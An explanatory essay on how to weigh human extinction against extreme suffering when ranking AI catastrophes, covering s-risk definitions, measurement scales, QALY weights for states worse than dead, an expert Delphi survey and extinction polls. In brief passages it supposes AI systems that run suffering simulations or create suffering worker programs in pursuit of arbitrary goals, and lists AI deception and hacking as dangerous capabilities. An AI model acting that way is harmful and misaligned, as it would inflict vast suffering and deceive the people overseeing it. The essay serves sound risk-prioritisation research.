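# Measuring the intensity of harm when ranking catastrophic AI outcomes

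## Why comparing extinction with extreme suffering needs a scale of intensity

Artificial intelligence could cause catastrophes that differ in kind as well as in size. In one, an AI system far more capable than people pursues a goal incompatible with their survival, and everyone dies. In another, a population stays alive, or the system creates a new one, and its members live in extreme suffering. Anyone who wants to reduce both risks with limited money and time has to rank them. The ranking depends partly on how likely each outcome is and partly on the intensity of the suffering, meaning how bad it is for each being per unit of time. Intensity has no natural unit, but health economists have been putting numbers on something close to it, the badness of severe illness, since the 1970s.

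### How the two outcomes came apart

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used the term "existential risk" for both extinction and extreme suffering, defining it as a risk that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom described risks by their scope (how many people they would affect), intensity (how badly they would affect each person) and probability, but gave intensity only two grades. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to cope with it. A "terminal" harm kills people or permanently cripples them, and Bostrom's examples for a single person include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. Human extinction and the permanent torment of all humanity therefore have the same scope and intensity in this classification.

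This suited Bostrom's purpose of identifying disasters from which humanity could never recover. Bostrom conceded in the 2002 paper that counting sudden extinction as a disaster assumes that it is not worse to be alive. In a note to *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) added that some theories of value allow for states "much worse than nonexistence or death", and that one could extend the scale to a grade of "hellish severity", but did not explore that grade. The paper's rule of thumb for altruists is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which by itself gives no reason to prefer extinction to endless torment, or the reverse.

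The Center on Long-Term Risk is a research group that works mainly on preventing large-scale suffering. In its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), Althaus and Gloor objected that Bostrom's definition "lumps together" extinction and vast suffering, although many value systems would agree that extinction is not the worst that could happen. They separately defined suffering risks, or s-risks, as risks of suffering in amounts that are significant relative to all the expected future suffering we could influence. In the Center's talk *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel defined an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering of cosmic extent, in an amount "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Daniel also disputed the idea that death is the most severe harm, since a lifetime of torture with no chance of escape is arguably worse than a fatal car crash.

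Most s-risks would also be existential risks, but not all. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. That civilisation would have lost little of its potential, yet its unhappy members would outnumber all the humans who have ever lived by many orders of magnitude. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, lists irrecoverable collapse and dystopias under existential risk, but then follows the older usage and treats the term as interchangeable with extinction risk.

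An AI system could cause an s-risk without being cruel. In Daniel's example, a system with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, plans by running simulations that contain minds able to suffer. It might also create worker programs in which suffering guides behaviour, much as pain teaches people not to touch a hot plate. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adds deliberate harm by malevolent or vengeful agents, and natural suffering that a future civilisation does nothing to stop. Philosophers disagree about whether software could suffer at all.

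### Four factors, one of them without a unit

It is tempting to conclude that s-risks, as the worst outcomes, should come first. Daniel called that argument flawed. Probability matters too, and so does how easily anyone could prevent the outcome and how many people are already trying. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. So the comparison needs some arithmetic, and if we leave aside the cost of prevention, the simplest version is a product:

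expected harm = probability × number of beings × duration × intensity

Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that there is a 1 percent chance that ten billion beings will suffer for a hundred years each. That comes to ten billion expected years of suffering. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills eight billion people who would otherwise have lived another forty years on average. That comes to 32 billion expected years of lost life. If a year of the suffering is as bad as a year of ordinary life is good, the extinction risk is about three times worse. If a year of the suffering is ten times as bad as that, the suffering risk is about three times worse. (Run backwards, the same sum gives the intensity at which the two risks weigh equally.)

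People can dispute every figure here. Counting future generations would greatly increase the extinction total, since Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could still support at least 10¹⁶ human lives, and the suffering total could grow in the same way if AI systems spread through space. But these disputes are about numbers of beings and years, which are units everyone understands. No one has a similarly clear understanding of what it means for an hour of agony to be a hundred times as bad as an hour of toothache.

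The dead do not suffer, so on this way of counting, the harm of extinction is the loss of the good life that people would otherwise have had. Comparing it with extreme suffering therefore requires a single scale for the intensity of suffering and the goodness of ordinary life, with nonexistence as the point between them. Althaus and Gloor use the term "normative exchange rate" for how much happiness, by a person's own values, can counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Multiplying and adding in this way is a moral position. Bostrom adopts it openly as a simplifying assumption, while DiGiovanni describes views that give some suffering lexical priority, so that no amount of a lesser good can balance it.

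### What kind of number intensity has to be

The standard account of how much information different measurements carry grew out of a dispute about sensation. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone could measure human sensation, and ended in disagreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how the numbers can be changed without losing information.

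An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's example is mineral hardness, where a higher number means a harder mineral and any other numbers in the same order would serve equally well. On an interval scale, the differences between values are also meaningful. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but the zero is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. One can multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant (x′ = ax + b) without losing information, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero, so it makes sense to call one value double another. One can change its unit (x′ = ax), as from inches to feet, but cannot shift its zero. Lengths, counts and durations are measured on ratio scales. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal scales.

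Statisticians have long disputed this scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to its use in designing statistical software. Their objection concerns data analysis, but using only an ordering causes problems in simple arithmetic as soon as probabilities are involved.

In this example, the possible outcomes are a good future, extinction, and a future of extreme suffering. Scales A and B below rank them in the same order and differ only in how much worse they rate extreme suffering than extinction. Policy X has a 10 percent chance of leading to extinction, and Policy Y has a 2 percent chance of leading to extreme suffering. Otherwise, each policy leads to the good future.

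| | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 100 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Extreme suffering | −100 | −1,000 |
| Expected value of policy X | 90 | 90 |
| Expected value of policy Y | 96 | 78 |

Policy Y ranks higher than the alternative on scale A but lower on scale B, so two people can agree that extreme suffering is worse than extinction, agree on every probability, and still disagree about which risk to run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the general problem. The average of 2 and 4 is higher than the average of 0 and 5, but an ordinal scale allows the 5 to be replaced with a 10, which reverses the result. This reversal can't happen on an interval scale. Doubling every value on scale A and adding 50 still leaves policy Y ahead, 242 to 230.

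Decision theorists use gambles to measure the distances between outcomes. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If the traveller finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as attractive as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The same test separates the two scales in the table. Someone who holds scale A would swap certain extinction for a gamble with equal chances of the good future and extreme suffering, while someone who holds scale B would accept the gamble only if the chance of the good future were about 91 percent.

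However, the gambles measure only one person's preferences. Two travellers could give identical answers even if one thinks the options range from hellish to wonderful and the other thinks they are all rather bad. Averaging people's answers therefore requires a further assumption about how their scales compare.

Even an interval scale is not enough once durations or populations differ. Ten years at a value of 0.5 total 5, and twenty years at a value of 0.2 total 4, so the ten years rank higher. But an interval scale permits adding 1 to both values, which changes the totals to 15 and 24 and reverses the ranking. Multiplying intensity by years and by the number of beings therefore requires a scale whose zero is not set by convention.

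### The scale that health economists built

Health economists have a scale with such a zero. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for its quality. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that full health has a weight of 1 and being dead has a weight of 0, with most other states in between. In an example from *Health Technology Assessment Process for Oncology Drugs*, a treatment that adds two years of life at a weight of 0.5 gains one QALY.

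Death has a value of 0 because the model multiplies the value of time by the value of health. *Time and lexicographic preferences in the valuation of EQ-5D-Y* gives the model as V(T, Q) = L(T) × U(Q), where T is a number of years, Q is a state of health, L is the value of the duration and U is the value of the state. Researchers usually let L(T) equal T. Zero years in any state of health amount to immediate death, so a person should be indifferent between zero years in a good state and zero years in a terrible one. Given that condition, being dead has a value of 0. *What if 0 is not equal to 0?* argues that one person's zero need not mean the same as another's.

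In this construction, a state of health can fall below 0. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) describes a person who finds two prospects equally good: five years in full health and then death, or ten years in full health, ten years in some bad state, and then death. The ten bad years must cancel five healthy ones, so 5 = 10 + 10u, and the weight u of the bad state is −0.5. Health economists call this a state worse than dead. At a weight of −1, a year in the state would cancel one year of full health, and at −10 it would cancel ten. Weights cannot exceed 1, but in theory they have no lower limit. Equal differences are supposed to mean the same above and below 0. Analysts conventionally treat an improvement from −0.2 to 0 as identical to one from 0 to 0.2, as *Protocols for TTO Valuations of Health States Worse than Dead* (Tilling, Devlin and Tsuchiya, 2008) points out.

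Researchers who measure the global burden of disease use a scale that runs the other way. Their unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), is one lost year of healthy life. It combines the years people lose by dying early with the years they live in poor health, using a disability weight to set how much of each unhealthy year counts as lost. The weight ranges from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss equivalent to being dead, so the scale has no values for states worse than dead.

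Neither kind of weight measures intensity directly. QALY weights usually express the preferences of the general public, whose members may never have experienced the states they judge. Conventional QALY calculations also rely on the assumption that the value of a state does not depend on how long a person spends in it. This assumption allows intensity to be separated from duration, but Turner and colleagues call it restrictive, and it seems least plausible for agony that lasts decades.

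Health economics is still the natural place to look for a method, because its practitioners have had to compare suffering and death on one scale and act on the results. Turner and colleagues trace the term QALY (quality-adjusted life year) to the early 1970s and its first proposed use in cost-effectiveness analysis to 1977. Its use grew in the 1990s, as health systems adopted formal assessments of new treatments. With a common unit, officials can compare how much health the same money would buy if spent on a hepatitis treatment or a measles vaccination programme.

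The sign of a weight can decide such a case. Schneider imagines a patient, Alice, whose state of health has a weight of −0.1, and a new treatment that would extend her life in that state by ten years at no extra cost. On the standard calculation, those years count as a loss of one QALY, so the recommendation is to withhold the treatment, even if Alice desperately wants it. Schneider argues that no health system should count extra years of a patient's life as a loss, without denying that there are states worse than dead.

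## How expert surveys and official thresholds score the severity of AI risks

Some specialists in AI risk rate the severity of catastrophes on a short scale with labelled levels. Others, including lawmakers and AI companies, set a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage above which a harm counts as severe or catastrophic. Specialists rarely use anything like a QALY. Neither method was designed to distinguish extinction from extreme suffering, although both produce figures that look ready to use in an expected-harm calculation.

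### The MIT-led Delphi study

In a Delphi study, a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, panellists see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* to compare 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination to new weapons. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Panellists rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

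For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, according to how likely each level of harm was in the next five years. The experts did this once on the assumption that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once on the assumption that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. A rubric described the five levels for ten areas of harm. These are three of the ten:

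| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | Limited restrictions at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions affecting thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands |
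| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations or near-total suppression, affecting up to millions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Complete abolition of rights, or a global catastrophe affecting millions |

The other areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, discriminatory treatment, democratic norms and privacy.

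The panel thought that, if nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. It gave the highest chance, 21.5 percent, to "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that could cause mass harm through skills such as deception, hacking or weapons design. Assuming pragmatic efforts, the panel lowered that estimate to 12 percent and the mean severity of each risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. Even with those efforts, it gave all 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing catastrophe.

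### What a mean severity of 3.49 conceals

The mean severity of a risk is the sum of the five level numbers, each multiplied by its probability. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm, which for physical harm means fewer than a hundred casualties, scores 3. A risk with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophic harm, which for physical harm means more than a million deaths, also scores 3 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5). The levels form an ordinal scale, but averaging them treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2.

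In the study's results, four risks had almost the same mean severity and a fifth was close behind, but their chances of catastrophe differed more. The last column below shows how the means would change if the catastrophic level counted as 10 and the other levels stayed the same.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Mean if catastrophe counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 4.57 |
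| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 4.32 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 4.54 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 4.37 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 4.08 |

Scoring catastrophic outcomes higher than 5 can move power centralisation ahead of competitive dynamics (AI developers or states racing each other) and turn a near tie among the top risks into a visible gap. The rubric gives no reason to choose 5 over 10 or 10,000. The intervals are wide enough that even the original order is uncertain. Collecting more answers would narrow them, but it would not show how much worse a catastrophic outcome is than a severe one.

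The scale also stops at level 5, which for physical harm covers everything from one million deaths to the death of everyone, about eight billion people. A panellist worried about a pandemic that kills two million and a panellist worried about extinction would both put their points on level 5. This is a worse problem than unequal steps when comparing extinction with extreme suffering, because both outcomes fall in the top level and the scale cannot rank them.

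Suffering itself is not one of the ten areas. The physical-harm column places severe injury without loss of life at level 2, "minor", however many people are injured. The higher levels mention casualties, which can include the wounded, but a casualty count doesn't measure how badly each person is hurt. A broken arm and a year of torture would each count as one casualty. A future in which captors keep millions of people in agony but nobody dies could still reach level 5 through the human-rights column, since the captors would presumably have abolished the captives' rights. That rating would be the same however much or little the captives suffered.

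The rubric works even less well for suffering in AI systems. The 24 risks included "AI welfare and rights", which 48 experts named as a subject they knew. None of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems, so the survey's guidance was to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". The experts found this hard, and several wrote that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the risk out of their main figure and warned against taking its low ratings as a sign that experts think it unimportant.

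The severity scale barely registered one expert's concern about an unlikely but extreme outcome. The expert thought it almost certain that the risk amounts to nothing, but put a chance of about one in a million on systems capable of suffering. In that case, the expert wrote, people might instantly cause suffering "many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming ever put together". Moving one millionth of the probability from level 1 to level 5 raises the mean severity by only 0.000004. But if the suffering were a million times as bad as a catastrophe that just reaches level 5, its expected harm would equal that of such a catastrophe happening with certainty. Whether the expert's risk is trivial or enormous therefore depends on the intensity and scale of the suffering, which the survey did not measure.

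Saeri and colleagues point out that outcomes placed at the same severity level may not be equally bad across areas. "Authoritarian lock-in" and a million deaths both count as catastrophic, although lock-in might be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths. They think agreeing on a better scale would take a separate Delphi study.

The columns for deaths and money already disagree. At the upper end of level 3, 99 casualties stand beside $100 million, or about $1 million each. At the upper end of level 4, a million deaths stand beside $10 billion, which is $10,000 each. Level 5 begins at a million deaths or $100 billion, which brings the figure back up to $100,000. (Part of the jump comes from a late change. Six pilot testers thought $10 billion too low for a catastrophe, so the researchers raised the bar tenfold, and a loss of $50 billion now falls between levels 4 and 5.)

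### Thresholds in deaths and dollars

Laws and company policies need a point at which duties begin, and a single threshold can set this without ranking the harms above it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers the risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company's policy for testing and safeguarding dangerous models, covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

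Researchers who study global catastrophes use much higher thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* cites a proposal by Bostrom and Ćirković (2011) to count a disaster as a global catastrophe if it kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion. According to the same article, the Global Challenges Foundation uses a threshold of a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, which is about 16 million times the number of victims in the Californian definition.

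Each pair of numbers also implies a dollar value per victim. The Californian threshold implies $20 million, and Bostrom and Ćirković's implies $1 million. OpenAI's looser wording suggests something like $100 million, a thousand times the figure at the bottom of the Delphi study's top level. The two halves of each definition are joined by "or" and were probably not meant to be traded against each other. But anyone who ranks risks by their chance of being "catastrophic" implicitly accepts that trade.

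The Californian and OpenAI definitions include non-fatal harm, and count a grave or serious injury the same as a death. This makes sense for a legal trigger. On a health scale where being dead is 0, it would give serious injury a weight of 0 too, which is far too low for most injuries and too high for any state worse than death. Neither definition would cover an event that caused vast suffering in software without hurting people or damaging property or the economy.

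The choice of threshold also changes the probabilities. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study, argues that most frameworks for governing risk would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years "intolerable". That catastrophe starts at one million deaths or equivalent harm in another category. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold nearer 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The forecasters were different people, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Still, using the panel's 21.5 percent as a probability of extinction in a calculation would be a mistake.

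### Questions that merge extinction with other outcomes

The best-known surveys that ask directly about extinction combine it with other outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research organisation. One question was how good or bad "for humans" it would be to have machines that outperform people at every task. Respondents divided their probability among several outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of these respondents, 38 percent gave that outcome at least a 10 percent chance. An earlier survey, quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), had the same category. Its median probabilities were 20 percent for an "extremely good" outcome and 5 percent for an "extremely bad" one.

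Extinction is only an example in this category, which would also include a future of endless torment. A respondent who thinks torment is a thousand times worse than extinction has no way to indicate that. The words "for humans" also exclude any suffering in AI systems, so the correct answer would be "extremely good" if people flourished while trillions of digital workers suffered.

To find out whether respondents had milder disasters in mind, AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Somewhat more people gave this a 10 percent chance than gave one to an extremely bad outcome, even though it should describe a narrower set of outcomes. Perhaps some respondents do not regard disempowerment as extremely bad, or perhaps the wording affected their answers.

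The median answer to this question was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Press coverage left out half of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* summarises the headlines of early January 2024 as a 5 percent chance that AI could "wipe out humanity". According to the article, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part and doubted that most people who answer such surveys carry out a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how extinction would come about. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern. Her reply is a fair defence of asking the question, but it does not help readers separate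 the outcomes that the question combines.

Single-number estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe have since reached a far larger audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "an online panic" in September 2026, when millions of people learned that leading researchers put those odds at 10 percent, 20 percent or more.

A February 2026 survey of people who work on these risks full time also combined extinction and disempowerment in one question. The 59 respondents, all leaders in AI safety and existential risk attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median was 25 percent and their mean 34 percent, with answers from 5 to 95 percent. The group consists largely of people who already believed the danger was serious, so their high estimates are unsurprising.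 Their comments are more useful than the estimates because they show that respondents interpreted the question differently. One put extinction itself below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it.

Suppose an answer of 25 percent consists of 5 percent for extinction and 20 percent for disempowerment. On the earlier illustrative scale, a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and extreme suffering −1,000. The survey answer is the same whether disempowered humans live fairly well, at 50, or in extreme suffering. But disempowerment contributes +10 to the expected value of the future in the first case and −200 in the second.

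### Probabilities that depend on the answer format

Very small probabilities would still be hard to elicit with separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives evidence on this from a tournament the institute ran in 2022 with 169 people, some of them experts in particular risks and others "superforecasters" with strong records of accurate prediction. The institute rewarded participants for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave it 3 percent.

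The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, they gave median estimates of 5 percent for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction from AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample were first shown examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. They then gave their own estimates in the form "1 in X". The medians were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

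| Extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

As an illustration, if extinction took forty years of life from each of eight billion people, a 2 percent chance of it would mean 6.4 billion expected years lost. A chance of 1 in 30 million would mean fewer than 11,000. The layout of a survey form can therefore affect the result more than whether an analyst treats extreme suffering as ten or a thousand times as bad as ordinary life is good.

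The experiment does not show which answer is closer to the truth. The second format introduced odds and a list of examples at the same time, and several of the examples were very improbable events that could have lowered the answers. Asking for a percentage may also raise answers, since people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99. The organisers did not run this comparison on superforecasters or experts, whose answers would probably change less because they are likely to have firmer opinions or more practice with small numbers. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an estimate by a factor of several hundred.

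When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 of the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, so their accuracy gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent to the experts' 3 percent. Individual forecasts varied far more than those two medians did. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of 163 forecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero. For those seven, the expected harm is zero however bad extinction would be, so measuring its intensity would make no difference.

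*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard, whose members chose from ranges instead of writing a number. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. The paper lists several possible reasons for the difference, including the use of ranges, a self-selected audience, a small change in wording and two years of progress in AI.

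Experts on the Delphi panel divided 100 points among five severity categories, which may have encouraged them to put a few points in each. That would help explain why the panel gave even exposure to toxic content a 5 percent chance of catastrophe after mitigation. An expert who thought the true chance was one in ten thousand would have had to give the catastrophe category 0.01 points.

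## Trade-off interviews and the first numbers for states worse than dead

Health economists ask people what they would give up to escape an illness, either some years of life or some chance of surviving, whereas the Delphi researchers asked people to place AI risks on a scale of labelled levels. Time and probability have natural units, and a short calculation turns each answer into a weight on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. This works fairly well for states that people prefer to death, but states they consider worse than death needed a different task. Some of the resulting weights were so low that most analysts rescaled them before using them.

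### Trading years of life for better health

The health economist George Torrance and colleagues introduced the time trade-off in 1972, because people struggled with the probabilities in an older method, the standard gamble, as Lugnér and Krabbe recount in *An overview of the time trade-off method* (2020). An interviewer describes a state of health and offers two lives. One lasts ten years in that state and ends in death. The other is shorter but healthy. The interviewer changes the length of the healthy life until the respondent finds the two equally good. If that happens at x healthy years, then

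10 × u = x × 1, so u = x/10

where u is the value of a year in the state. Someone who would swap ten years in the state for six healthy ones gives it a value of 0.6.

The lowest possible answer in this task is 0, since nobody can live a negative number of healthy years. A respondent who would rather die now than spend ten years in the state can only answer x = 0. Of the 369 studies that Tilling and colleagues reviewed, 333 assumed that every state was better than dead.

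In the 1990s, the Measurement and Valuation of Health (MVH) group at the University of York set out to value every health state that the EuroQol questionnaire, now called the EQ-5D, can describe. The questionnaire covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, with three levels for each, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. Researchers write each state as five digits, from 11111, which has no problems, to 33333, the worst, which includes extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. The group asked a representative sample of the British public to value 42 of the states and estimated the rest with the statistical model described in *Modelling valuations for health states*.

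Before the main study, the group compared four kinds of interview in a trial with 335 people. Dolan (1997), in *Issues in the Valuation of Health Outcomes*, reports that a time trade-off with a sliding board gave the most complete answers, and that these were among the most stable when interviewers returned about ten weeks later. The board version was also the only one of the four to give 33333 a median value below zero, so the choice of interview determined whether the typical respondent appeared to prefer death. Dolan, who belonged to the group at the time, suggests that the time trade-off may make people think harder than the standard gamble does about spending ten years in such a state without change. That would not explain why the group's other time trade-off, which used a booklet instead of a board, gave no negative median.

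### The task for states worse than dead

The British interview had a sorting question, whose place in the sequence *Influenced from the start* describes. The interviewer asked whether the respondent would prefer ten years in the state or immediate death. Anyone who chose death went on to a different task. One option was still to die at once. The other was to spend 10 − x years in the state, then x years in full health, and then die. The opening offer was five years of each. If the respondent still preferred death, the interviewer shortened the bad period and lengthened the healthy one until the respondent had no preference. At that point the bad years exactly cancel the healthy ones:

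(10 − x) × u + x × 1 = 0, so u = −x/(10 − x)

Someone who is indifferent at five bad years and five healthy ones gives the state a value of −1. Someone who would accept at most two bad years in return for eight healthy ones gives it −4.

Torrance's earlier version of this task put the healthy years first. As Tilling and colleagues explain, a respondent might then plan to enjoy the good years and commit suicide before the bad ones began, which would make the answer meaningless. The York group therefore reversed the order. But its version requires people to believe in a full recovery from a state that may well be terminal in reality. The order could also affect the value if people mind a state less when they have something better to look forward to.

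The answers have no natural lower limit, because as a respondent demands more healthy years, the formula divides a growing number by a shrinking one. The lowest value a study can record therefore depends on the shortest stay in the state that the interviewer offers. The British study moved in steps of three months, so its lowest possible value was −9.75/0.25 = −39.

| Smallest step | Most extreme offer | Lowest possible value |
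|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 year in the state, 9 healthy years | −9 |
| Three months | 3 months in the state, 9¾ healthy years | −39 |
| One month | 1 month in the state, 9 years 11 months healthy | −119 |
| One day | 1 day in the state, the rest healthy | about −3,650 |

The same respondent, with the same opinion of the same state, could end up in any row. The gaps between possible values also become very large near the bottom of the scale. With three-month steps, moving from 5 to 5.25 healthy years lowers the value from −1 to −1.1, but moving from 9.5 to 9.75 lowers it from −19 to −39. Someone who thought a year in the state was 25 times as bad as a healthy year is good would have to give an answer scored at either −19 or −39.

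Some people refuse to accept a health state on any terms. *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, an interview study, describes a woman who had experienced mental illness and would not accept the worst state no matter how many healthy years came with it. Her answer implies a value of minus infinity. Researchers usually censor such answers by recording them at the lowest value the method allows.

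A negative value may also reflect something other than suffering. In *Measuring Preferences for Health States Worse than Death*, Patrick, Starks and colleagues (1994) asked well adults and nursing home residents about severe constant pain, dementia and coma. Most respondents considered severe constant pain better than death. They more often rated dementia and coma as equal to or worse than death, although a person in a coma presumably feels little or nothing. Some respondents were probably rejecting dependence or the loss of their minds. Their answers do express preferences about how to live, but they don't measure the intensity of pain.

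### How −39 became −0.975

Most analysts who built value sets for the EQ-5D did not use the raw negative values. The best-known rescaling, from Patrick and colleagues, replaces each negative value v with v/(1 − v). Since v is −x/(10 − x), the new value is −x/10, which can never go below −1. Torrance suggested dividing every negative value by the size of the lowest possible one, in this case 39. A third approach, truncation, sets every value below −1 to −1.

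| Healthy years demanded (x) | Raw value | v/(1 − v) | Divided by 39 | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.009 | −0.33 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.026 | −1 |
| 7.5 | −3 | −0.75 | −0.077 | −1 |
| 9 | −9 | −0.9 | −0.231 | −1 |
| 9.75 | −39 | −0.975 | −1 | −1 |

The York group used v/(1 − v). With that formula, a state that is 39 times as bad as another in someone's raw answers comes out less than twice as bad. Dividing by 39 keeps the ratios between negative values but puts them on a different scale from the positive ones. A respondent who answered x = 5 said that five years in the state would cancel five years of full health. After the division, those five years appear to cancel less than seven weeks of full health. Tilling and colleagues note that Patrick's group itself warned against reading rescaled values as utilities on the same scale as the positive ones.

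Lamers (2007), in *The transformation of utilities for health states worse than death*, applied all three methods to Dutch interviews with 298 people. The linear method gave the smallest prediction errors and truncation the largest. This is weak evidence for the linear method, because compressing the answers into a narrow range also tends to shrink the errors. Lamers concluded that the choice of method is arbitrary, that it affects the final value set, and that analysts should consider using medians.

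### Whether anything justifies a limit of −1

The most practical reason for a limit is that a few respondents can dominate an average. Suppose that 99 people give a state a value of 0.5 and one person gives it −39. The mean falls to about 0.1. If the interviewer had used one-month steps and the same person had answered −119, the mean would be about −0.7. A single answer of minus infinity would leave no usable mean. Outliers cause the same problem in statistical models, and *A Median Model for Predicting United States Population-Based EQ-5D Health State Preferences* gives this as the reason most earlier modelling studies rescaled their data.

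This problem can also be dealt with without changing the values. One option is to use the median, which in the example stays at 0.5 whatever the last person says. Another is to add up everyone's years before dividing. If one respondent sets five bad years against five healthy ones, and another sets three bad months against 9.75 healthy years, their values average −20. Adding up the years first gives 5.25 bad years against 14.75 healthy ones, for a value of −2.8. *Revisiting United States valuation of EQ-5D states* (2011) applied three estimators of this general kind to American answers and found that 203, 42 or 3 of the 243 states were worse than dead, depending on the estimator. The paper dismisses the figure of 203 as implausible but prefers either of the other two value sets to the original, rescaled one.

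Medians can hide how low the answers about extreme suffering go. If 40 percent of respondents answered −39, the median would be no lower than if that 40 percent had answered 0. Many people give low answers for the worst states. Richardson and Hawthorne (2001), in *Negative Utility Scores and Evaluating the AQoL All Worst Health State*, asked Australians about the worst state in their own questionnaire, which combines unbearable pain with extreme anxiety or depression, near-blindness, isolation and complete dependence. Of 149 respondents, 113 put it no higher than death. Of these, 86 wanted more than five healthy years out of the ten, which means a raw value below −1, and 57 of those 86 wanted more than eight, which means a value below −4. A lower limit of −1 therefore overrides the answers of most of this sample.

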